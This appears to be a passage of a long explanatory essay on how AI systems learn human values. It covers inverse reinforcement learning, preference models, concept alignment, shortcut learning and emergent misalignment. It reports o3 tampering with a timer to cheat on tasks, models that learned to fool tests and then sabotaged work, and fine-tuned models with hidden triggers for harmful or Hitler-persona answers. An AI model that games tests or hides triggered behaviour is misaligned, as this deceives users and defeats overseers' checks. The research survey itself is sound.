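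There is evidence that a trained model can identify what a user wants and still act against it. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by tampering with the timer that measured how fast its program ran. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether its actions matched the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten.

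Yudkowsky had offered a reason to expect this in *AGI Ruin* (2022). A system with false beliefs makes predictions that fail, and those failures correct the beliefs. Only the trainers' judgments correct wrong preferences, and those judgments can be mistaken. This is a good argument that systems will tend to know people's values better than they act on them. It doesn't show that training can't close the gap, and most models do what their users mean most of the time.

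### Does "suffering" mean the same to a machine?

Barnett's proposal assumes that the model's concepts match people's, including in cases no one has discussed. Armstrong points out that science offers limited help with this. Physicists refined the idea of heat and biologists dropped the idea of a vital force, in both cases because the new concepts predicted the world better. A system told to avoid human suffering has to extend the concept of suffering to fit a better theory of the brain, not drop it, and observation alone doesn't determine how to extend it.

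Researchers use the term "concept alignment" for the attempt to match a machine's concepts to people's. Sunayana Rane and colleagues (2023) argue that it must come before any attempt to learn values. In their example, a person walks the long way round some blocks in a maze, although the blocks have notches the person could pass through. An observer who assumes that the person saw the notches will conclude that they enjoy the longer route, but they may have taken the blocks for solid walls. The observer has to work out how the person sees the maze before working out what the person wants.

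Psychologists can measure whether two minds group things alike without asking either for a definition. Changde Du and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They repeatedly gave a model three of 1,854 everyday objects, in words for ChatGPT-3.5 and in pictures for Gemini Pro Vision, and asked which was the odd one out. The team collected 4.7 million judgements, covering less than half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible sets of three.

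The team then used a program to find a compact description of each object, made up of 66 numbers, none below zero, that were adjusted to fit the judgements. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, so two objects are similar if both score highly on the same things. The chance that a model picks a particular pair as belonging together is e raised to that pair's similarity, divided by the sum of e raised to the similarity of each of the three possible pairs. If a sofa and a chair have a similarity of 2 and each has a similarity of 0 to a banana, the banana is the odd one out with a probability of e² ÷ (e² + 1 + 1), or about 79%.

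Nobody chose what the 66 numbers should stand for, but most had an obvious meaning, such as whether an object was an animal or food. Many corresponded to dimensions that earlier researchers had found in millions of human judgements. The similarities the models found between objects also matched patterns of activity in parts of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and places. But people relied more than the models on visual features such as colour and shape, and less on what kind of thing an object was.

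This is good evidence that training on human language and pictures produces roughly human groupings of ordinary objects. But sofas and bananas are easy cases, and a machine that shared our concepts of them would be no use to us in a world without people. The experiment did not test anything like a molecular smiley face, or concepts like cruelty or consent.

Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths (2023) tested whether models learn better from examples when they judge similarity as people do. Among 491 image-recognition models, those with the most and the least human-like similarity judgements learned new categories from a few examples better than those in between. A model can therefore learn quickly while grouping things very differently from people. The human-like models also performed better on altered images and new kinds of picture.

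An AI system may not need to match human judgment exactly. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that image models still make mistakes no person would make, especially on images designed to fool them, but may be reliable enough for practical use. The essay still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to keep a system smarter than people from seeking power over them.

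Some researchers think a match is likely for a deeper reason. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the structure of the world leads very different minds to certain concepts. The air in a room contains a vast number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure summarise almost everything about them that matters to someone on the other side of the room. Any mind that has to predict things at a distance has a reason to discover those summaries. The hypothesis resembles Lewis's idea of natural properties, except that researchers can test it by looking inside trained networks.

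Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) found some support for this idea. They compared which things are represented as similar in language models, trained only on text, and in vision models, trained only on images. The two matched more closely as the models improved, but the match was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Human values are much less clearly a natural abstraction than temperature is. In *Alignment by Default* (2020), Wentworth argued that if they are one, a system might learn the concept from ordinary data, and a modest number of imperfect examples might then be enough to point to it. He put the chance that AI would turn out well in this way at about 10%. One obstacle is that a system can also learn about the process that produced the labels. "What the labellers will approve of" fits the labels better than "what is good", because it also fits the labellers' mistakes.

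A commenter on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* argues that a system that knows more about the world needs less information to specify anything in it, including both the intended goal and its rivals. For example, a system ignorant of human life might need 1,000 bits to describe kindness and 990 to describe whatever people approve of. After reading the internet, it might need only 20 and 10. Kindness is now far easier to specify, but the gap is still 10 bits, so a weighting like Solomonoff's favours approval as heavily as before.

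These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Examples could also overcome such a preference. A teacher could mark as bad a case in which people approved of something only because someone had deceived them. This would separate kindness from approval, but the teacher has to recognize the deception to mark the case correctly.

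## What do choices and demonstrations reveal about what someone wants?

People show what they want through their actions as well as their judgments. A lodger who works out what the owner is trying to do at the fridge can pursue the same aim in any kitchen, perhaps more efficiently than the owner does, whereas one who only copies the owner's movements wouldn't know what to do at a different fridge.

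In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers usually write the reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer the reward function from behaviour. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published some of the first methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Economists had been asking similar questions since the 1970s. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that a pattern in people's past behaviour may not hold when circumstances change, so predicting what they will do next requires knowing what they want.

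### The walk to the café

Suppose the owner of the flat walks to a café every morning, either along the canal to a bridge or along the main road to a square. One last stretch leads from either place to the café. The owner mildly enjoys the canal, which is worth 2, is indifferent to the road, which is worth 0, and values the last stretch, with coffee at the end, at 10. A reward one step later counts for nine-tenths as much (a discount factor of 0.9), so the canal route is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 and the road route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

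Someone watching sees only that the owner takes the canal. A reward of zero everywhere fits this behaviour, and any other, because it makes all options equally good. Ng and Russell proposed picking a reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the zero reward, but it also attributes to the owner the strongest preference the method allows, when the owner may hardly care which route they take.

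In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described another way for different rewards to produce the same behaviour. Give each place s any number Φ(s), called its potential, with zero for the place where the journey ends. Then change the reward for taking action a at s and arriving at s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Engineers call this reward shaping and use it to give a system hints that speed up its learning. It doesn't change which behaviour is best, because each potential along the way is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. Every route from home gains or loses the same amount.

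If the bridge has a potential of −10 and everywhere else has zero, the canal path is now worth 2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7, and the stretch from the bridge to the café is worth 10 + 10 = 20. The canal route still totals −7 + 0.9 × 20 = 11. Someone with these rewards dislikes the canal and loves the stretch after the bridge, but takes the same walk every morning as someone who enjoys the canal.

The two people can behave differently when something changes. The table gives each route's value as first observed, then for a more impatient owner with a discount factor of 0.5, and finally when roadworks divert the main road to the bridge.

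| Situation | Enjoys the canal: canal route | Enjoys the canal: road route | Dislikes the canal: canal route | Dislikes the canal: road route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 11 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| More impatient | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Road diverted to the bridge | 11 | 9 | 11 | 18 |

A machine that had learned the wrong one of these rewards would recommend the road during the roadworks, while the owner would still prefer the canal. The 1999 proof extends to new street layouts, but only if the reward for each step follows the formula for the place where that step ends. A walk along the road that ended at the bridge would then be worth 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9, which would bring the total back to 9. But the machine never saw the road lead to the bridge, so nothing it observed requires it to assign that value to the walk.

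### What watching can settle

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards fit a person's behaviour, provided that the person makes mistakes of a known kind. They assumed that people usually take the better option but sometimes take a worse one, and do so less often the more it costs them. If π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a at s, every reward that fits has the form

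f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

Here λ measures how random the person's choices are, v is how much reward the person expects from each place onwards, and E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the places the action may lead to. The first term comes from the behaviour, but v can be any function, and the two terms containing it are a form of shaping. With three places and two actions at each, there are six rewards to find. The behaviour provides only three independent probabilities, so three unknowns remain, one for each place.

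Watching the same person under other conditions can remove these unknowns. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour under two discount factors, or in two environments that differ enough, can determine the reward up to an added constant. In the café example, if the owner became impatient and still preferred the canal, the watcher could rule out that the owner dislikes it. But no change of discount factor would reveal how much the owner values coffee, because both routes end with it. To learn that, the watcher would need to see a morning when the owner could also stay at home.

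In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh let the learner choose the environments in which it watches someone. The number of environments it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of situations, so doubling the situations adds only a fixed number of environments. They treated one kind of ambiguity as superficial, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes which actions are best.

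*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) classifies what each kind of evidence leaves uncertain about what someone wants, even when the evidence is unlimited. The table simplifies its main results. "Graded mistakes" means that people choose wrongly less often when the difference between the options is larger, and that the learner knows how the error rate depends on that difference.

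| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Behaviour without mistakes | Any reward with the same best actions |
| Behaviour with graded mistakes | Shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Choices between complete courses of action, without mistakes | At least some shaping and the scale of the rewards |
| Choices between complete courses of action, with graded mistakes | Some shaping, and rewards for steps no one can reach |
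| Choices between fragments of any length, with graded mistakes | Only rewards for impossible steps |

A learner gets more information from people who make mistakes if they err more often when the options are close, because their error rate shows how much better one option is than the other. Someone who never errs always picks the better option, however small the gap, so their choices don't show its size.

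Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the machine only has to act well in the environment where it watched people. Skalse and colleagues note an exception for choices made without mistakes, which give only a ranking. Someone may rank a holiday above a trip to the cinema and the cinema above staying in. The ranking doesn't show whether that person would swap the cinema for a coin toss between the holiday and staying in. A machine needs this information to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain.

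A change of environment is much more serious. Suppose the canal path is muddy on half of all mornings, and the owner has to choose a route before knowing whether it is. The owner's choices show that the path is worth 2 on average. It could be worth 4 when dry and 0 when muddy, or −96 when dry and 100 when muddy. After a month of rain the path is always muddy, and the machine's estimate of its worth could be 0, 100 or any other number. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this for rewards that depend on where an action leads. If the evidence doesn't settle how the reward is divided among outcomes, the learned reward is effectively unconstrained wherever the chances of those outcomes change. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, conclude that a learner in a new setting needs a further criterion for choosing between the behaviours that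 score best under the different rewards that fit the evidence.

### The planner and the reward

These methods assume a known relation between what people want and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner could infer without that assumption. They described a person as a reward and a planner. The planner turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, bias and confusion. They supposed that the learner already knows the person's behaviour perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and only has to divide it into a planner and a reward.

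For every possible reward, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour, so the division can assign the person any reward. The planner might always take the action with the highest immediate reward, where the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. It might always take the action with the lowest immediate reward, where the reward is -1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. Or it might ignore rewards and produce the same behaviour, with a reward of 0 everywhere. So the owner on the canal path may be a rational person who wants to be there, a perverse one who wants to be anywhere else, or someone with no goals.

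Further observation helped with shaping, but it doesn't help here, because all three pairs already predict everything the person would do in any environment. Like Wolpert's theorem about learning methods, the result means that a learner without assumptions has no basis for inference. Whatever the machine does for the person, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the behaviour.

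This doesn't matter to a machine that only imitates people, since every pair predicts the same actions. But *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the aim of learning what people care about well enough to achieve it better than they could themselves. A machine with that aim has to separate people's mistakes from their wishes. If it watched a keen but hopeless chess player and assumed the player wanted to lose, it would help the player lose.

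### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Preferring the simplest pair would not reliably rule out the pair with no goals or the rational and perverse pairs described above. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The pair with no goals consists of that program and a few extra lines that make it ignore rewards. The rational and perverse pairs also need only a few extra lines. All three are therefore about as short as a fitting pair can be, at least in any programming language that expresses such basic steps briefly.

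Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the pair most people would consider sensible is longer, because it has to record which actions were mistakes and how large each mistake was. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible account has to specify how far the digits moved each offer, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, both between cultures and within them, and the same person's view can change with the order of the questions.

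The claim that the sensible pair is longer is a conjecture, and which pair is favoured depends on it. Suppose the sensible pair needs 100 bits more than the behaviour alone and the pair with no goals needs 20 more. If each extra bit halves a pair's weight, as in Solomonoff's method, the pair with no goals is favoured by a factor of 2^80, or more than a trillion trillion. But perhaps the shortest program for human behaviour works by planning towards human goals. The sensible pair could then be the shortest of all, and if the pair with no goals were 20 bits longer, it would be about a million times less likely.

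Even then, simplicity would do little to rule out the exact opposite of the sensible pair of reward and planner. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the negative of whatever reward it receives leaves the behaviour unchanged and takes only a few extra bits to describe. Someone who wants to be healthy and often fails would then be described as someone who wants to be ill and often fails at that.

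Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the odd pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated doesn't exclude them either, because a pair can meet that condition by having no goals in some situations and, in the others, a reward for doing whatever it does.

Looking inside a person's head might help, but only with assumptions about what is in there. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only two particular cards in Bob's hand could beat. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confident manner, that he has those two cards. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Examining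 the program running in Alice's head would show which goal she has, but only if we already knew which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

### Would a few assumptions be enough?

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree, so some set of assumptions must work tolerably well. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and think people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a roughly rational way to pursue them. They hoped that a small number of these would let a machine infer the rest from data.

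The most common assumption in this field is that people make random mistakes, and make worse mistakes less often. This rules out a person who has no goals and a person who always does the worst thing. It works less well for someone who wants to stop smoking but smokes on nine days out of ten. Under this assumption, the 9 to 1 odds imply that smoking is better for this person than not smoking, by ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units on the method's scale. Another year of the same behaviour would strengthen that inference.

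A second assumption could correct this, for example that people are right about how they want their lives to go, whatever they do from day to day. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* suggested learning from what people say they want for their lives. The essay's author thought this assumption was better than most accounts of human error but might still be wrong, since people who say they want no one to manipulate them might be better off hearing a machine's arguments about their values. The commenter admitted that they were almost certainly wrong about some aspects of their own life.

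The reply is therefore partly right, because one or two modest assumptions are enough to rule out the absurd pairs. But deciding whether a habit is a weakness or a preference takes many more assumptions, and people don't agree on them.

The choice of assumptions also affects what a machine will do to people. If an advertising system pressures someone into a purchase and treats the purchase as proof that they wanted the product, it will classify the pressure as help. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the purchase is equally consistent with the system having overridden the person's wish not to buy. They add that even a machine with a correct model of an irrational person's wishes would have a reason to take over that person's decisions, because it could satisfy those wishes better.

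### Demonstrations of good answers

A machine can sometimes do well without learning what the reward is. For example, developers can fine-tune a language model on answers that experts have written as demonstrations. Most questions have many good answers, and the model needs to produce only one. A mathematical problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in method or wording.

The usual training method makes the experts' answers as probable as possible. It has good guarantees if experts choose their answers in one of a limited number of ways. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) make the weaker assumption that there is a limited number of possible rules for what counts as correct. An expert can then choose among the correct answers in any way.

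They proved that the usual method can fail under this assumption. Correct answers, like Gold's positive examples, can't show that a rule is too broad, so a model that follows an overly broad rule can get the same top score in training as one that follows the right rule.

Joshi and colleagues designed a different method that aims for one good answer instead of matching how often the expert gives each possible answer. If the expert is always right, the method's error rate shrinks roughly in proportion to (ln |R|)/m, where |R| is the number of possible rules of correctness and m is the number of demonstrations. The sample-size formula for labelled cases follows the same pattern. The guarantee is similarly limited to new questions from the same source as the old ones. It also ensures only that results are nearly as good as the expert's, so it doesn't remove errors that the expert makes consistently.

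### Which of two answers is better?

Developers also train chatbots on people's choices. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a network that predicts which answer people would prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually connect scores to choices with a formula named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater picks A is

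P(A over B) = e^(r(A)) ÷ (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))).

If A scores 3 and the other option scores 2, the rater picks A with a probability of e³ ÷ (e³ + e²), or about 73%. A lead of two points raises this to 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Training infers scores from choices. If raters pick A three times out of four, A's lead must be ln 3, or about 1.1 points.

Only the difference between the scores matters, so 103 and 102 fit the choices as well as 3 and 2 do. If raters only compare answers to the same question, a different constant can be added to the scores for each question without changing the fit. A poem with a score of 8 is then not necessarily better than a medical answer with a score of 5. This is harmless when the chatbot is choosing between two poems for the same request, but it can't use the scores to decide whether to work on the poem or the medical question.

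Estimating how much better one answer is also depends on the formula being right about how people make mistakes. Skalse and colleagues point out that many other patterns of error would not reveal this. If raters choose one answer three times out of four, that might reflect a small preference among careful raters or a large one among careless raters.

### Raters who differ

The formula assumes that everyone chooses according to the same set of scores. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a long one. The short answer scores ln 1.5, or about 0.4 points, higher, just as it would if every rater had the same slight preference for it. A chatbot trained to get the highest score would give short answers to everybody, including the 40% who never want them.

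Sometimes no scores fit, as when three equal groups of raters rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match this, A would have to score ln 2 above B, B ln 2 above C, and C ln 2 above A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and so predicts an even split on every pair, when the actual split is two to one.

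One solution is to learn what each person cares about separately. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives each value, such as safety or speed, its own reward function, and defines a person's "value system" as the weights they give to those values. Someone with weights of 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for safety will choose differently from someone with the reverse, even if they agree about which routes are fast and which are safe. The method learns both the reward functions and the weights from choices and demonstrations.

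Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested it in two simulations, one about firefighting and one about choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. The second was difficult because the values were correlated. If the fastest route is always the cheapest too, for instance, you can't tell from a driver's choices whether they care about speed or cost. The method must also be given a list of the relevant values in advance, so it can't discover one that isn't on the list.

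### What the rater thought was happening

In a 2017 experiment by Dario Amodei and colleagues, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it looked as if it was holding the ball, so the raters approved and rewarded the wrong behaviour.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose that a learner should connect a rating with what the rater believed had happened rather than what actually happened. They describe an event by its features, each present to some degree. For each feature, they multiply how strongly it is present by how much the rater cares about it, and the event's true value is the sum of these products. The rating is the same sum, except that it uses how strongly the rater believes each feature is present.

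Suppose a rater gives a robot 10 points for grasping a ball and 1 more for having its hand near the ball. A hand that is in front of the ball but not grasping it should get 1 point, but a rater who thinks it has grasped the ball gives it 11. A learner that treated that rating as correct would train the robot to hold its hand in front of the ball. If the learner instead accounted for the rater's mistaken belief, it would infer that grasping and being near are worth 11 together. If the rater then gives 1 point to a hand that is clearly beside the ball, the learner can subtract to find that grasping is worth 10. It can then infer that the hand in front of the ball should have received 1 point, even though no rater gave it that rating.

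The subtraction works only if the ratings are varied enough. If every video appeared to show either both features or neither, the learner could infer that the two are worth 11 together, but not what a hand near the ball is worth on its own. Lang and Forré proved that this ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about the videos vary enough that their sums and differences cover every combination of features that can really occur.

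A rater can also see everything and still have false beliefs. Someone who thinks antibiotics cure colds will prefer a chatbot that recommends them. A learner that ignores this belief will infer that the rater wants antibiotics. To recommend something useful, it must allow for the belief and infer that the rater wants to get well.

The learner needs to know the rater's beliefs in advance, because it can't infer them from ratings alone. A rater might give high marks to a hand in front of the ball because they want the ball grasped and were fooled into thinking it was, or because they saw the scene correctly and like that pose. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem with beliefs in place of the planner. Lang and Forré acknowledge that no one can write down a person's beliefs exactly. They show that a less exact model is enough if its features can be translated into the rater's in a way that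 is consistent with what the rater believes. They suggest building one from the concepts inside an existing AI model, but have not tested this.

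## Which rule do trained systems learn when several fit?

To find out which rule a system learns when several fit, researchers train it on examples that fit all of those rules, then test it on cases where the rules give different answers. The better experiments also have a control, a second system whose training differs only in the feature the researchers suspect of influencing which rule is learned.

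### Snow, coins and slow robots

In 2016 Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies. All the wolves were in snow and none of the huskies were, and on new photographs the classifier called an animal a wolf if there was snow behind it. The researchers had chosen the photographs to cause this mistake, to find out whether people would notice it, though the story is often retold as an accident. They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning, and ten of the students trusted it. Only three did after seeing which parts of each picture had led to the prediction. Researchers now call such mistakes shortcut learning, and they have since found many that nobody planned.

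The same examples and the same training method can even produce different rules. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated ones, and their results on the ordinary photographs did not predict which copies would do better on the pixelated ones.

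In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" both fit those levels. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent often missed it and ran on to the end. It still played well but pursued the wrong goal, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

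The failure became rarer as the team put the coin in random places in more of the training levels. When Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in just the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins from any part of it. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), found that a standard agent collected the coin in 59% of 50,000 test levels, but an agent running to the right will often bump into the coin on its way. The paper suggests that the agent's lead of 3.63 points over a baseline may have come only from avoiding monsters and lava. A second agent, which kept learning in the test levels without rewards, did learn to go for the coin.

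Reward models can also learn the wrong cause of people's choices. Suppose raters prefer videos in which a robot feeds a patient gently, and the gentle robots also happen to move slowly. A reward model may learn to reward slowness, and a robot trained on it might score highest by never delivering the food. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that irrelevant features, errors in the raters' choices and a reward model's incomplete view of the situation all made such mistakes worse. Training on the mistaken reward then drove systems into situations unlike those in the reward model's training data, where poor behaviour got high scores. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates this to the CoinRun failure, because in both cases a feature that merely accompanies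 the real goal can replace it.

### True facts that a model denied

Language models also learn shortcuts. Developers turn a network that continues text into an assistant by training it further on many separate collections of examples, each meant to teach one kind of behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces several odd habits to unintended patterns in these collections. The paper mostly studies Tülu 3, whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI published all its training data.

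About 11,000 of Tülu 3's training prompts taught it to reject false assumptions. Roughly 250 of these asked when someone had invented a thing they had not invented, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the right answer was always a denial. The intended rule was to deny false claims, but those 250 prompts fit equally well with a rule to deny the claim in any question about when someone invented something. Consistent with the second rule, Tülu 3 wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

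To check the cause, Murray and colleagues trained new models with different numbers of false and true invention questions. The models denied fewer true facts when the training data had fewer false questions or more true ones, which served as contrast cases. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false claims, so the models kept the skill they were meant to learn when the shortcut was corrected.

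The style of a question can have the same effect as its wording. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of a dataset used to train Tülu 3 to extract facts from documents, often with a one-word answer. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, another developer's model used as the control, hardly changed.

Commercial models behave similarly. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Murray and colleagues found such cases with a program that searches for failures, so their results don't show how often ordinary users encounter them. The researchers also can't inspect the training data of commercial models to confirm the cause.

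### Insecure code and other strange lessons

A shortcut makes a model apply a taught behavior in the wrong place, but fine-tuning can also produce harmful behavior that no example showed. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, recommended crimes and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate of harmful answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had selected, but only 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

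The team ran two controls. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Neither control made the model broadly harmful in the original tests. The second control used the same answers as the main experiment, so the code alone could not explain the result.

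The examples don't have to show anything harmful either. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced the effect with insecure code and with examples of cheating on tasks, then produced it with unpopular tastes in art, music and books, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Examples of popular tastes, used as a control, did not produce it.

In December 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a similar spread from harmless-looking facts. They wrote 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Each answer would fit many people, but hardly anyone else fits all 90. The questions asked for replies in an unusual format, and the team mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples. After this training, GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless a question asked for that format. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026),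 in *Conditional misalignment*, found that when asked for the format, models trained this way gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave harmful answers to 11% of unrelated questions. In another December experiment, a model trained on old-fashioned names for birds began to answer questions on other subjects as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

### What kind of assistant would say this?

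According to a popular explanation, fine-tuning a language model on an assistant's answers may change the model's estimate of what sort of character the assistant is. Language models train by predicting text from millions of writers, and it is easier to predict how a text continues if one can tell what sort of person wrote it. A character has attitudes to everything, so fine-tuning on code can also change the medical advice a model gives.

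Bayes' rule shows why the reason for a request would matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the assistant being malicious, and that a malicious assistant is ten times as likely as an honest one to add a security hole nobody asked for. Three such examples make the odds even, and three more make them 1,000 to 1 in favour of malice. If the user asked for insecure code to teach a class, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the odds would stay the same. The explanation is incomplete, because a careless assistant would also write insecure code.

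Tan and colleagues tested the idea with a method they called inoculation. They added an instruction to the training examples that accounts for the unwanted behaviour, then removed it after training. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The training answers were the same in both cases, so the instruction determined which habit carried over.

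The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Models trained with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" gave far fewer harmful answers once the instruction was removed, whether the training examples showed insecure code, cheating or odd tastes. Models trained on insecure code still wrote it. A placebo instruction, which said that the model writes code for users but did not mention the hidden errors, did not help.

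Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found the same pattern in a more realistic setting. They let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks from the company's own training by fooling the tests instead of solving the problems. The model went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

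These results fit the explanation about character, because an instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour leaves less to infer about the assistant's character. They also fit a simpler explanation that Tan and colleagues propose. Training changes a network less when it already predicts an example well, and the instruction makes the bad behaviour easier to predict. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training left less of it afterwards, as both explanations predict. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) improved the method by adding a small set of clean examples without the instruction, but its models still showed the bad behaviour when a prompt explicitly asked for it.

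Dubiński and colleagues found that several apparent remedies had only hidden the problem. They fine-tuned models on bad examples, applied a remedy, and asked test questions with and without a cue that recalled the bad examples.

| Training | Cue in the test | Harmful answers without cue | Harmful answers with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
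| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | A request to answer in a code template | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | A request to answer in a code template | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | A note that the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The first row covers one question, and the other rows are averages over eight. In the last row, models trained on code for teaching gave harmful answers, which weakens the best-known control in this research. The effect depended on the training data, since GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code almost never gave harmful answers with the same note. It also depended on the model, since GPT-4o trained on the teaching examples gave harmful answers only 0.3% of the time.

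The instruction used for inoculation can itself become a trigger for the unwanted behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on the Hitler answers with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them rarely or never called themselves Hitler afterwards, but did so almost every time they were given the instruction again. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time, although the copies differed only in their random starting points. D'Amour's image classifiers had diverged in the same way.

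Together, these experiments suggest that a model can learn several characters at once, along with cues for when to use each. A test will not reveal this kind of rival rule unless it includes the right cue.

### Looking for other explanations

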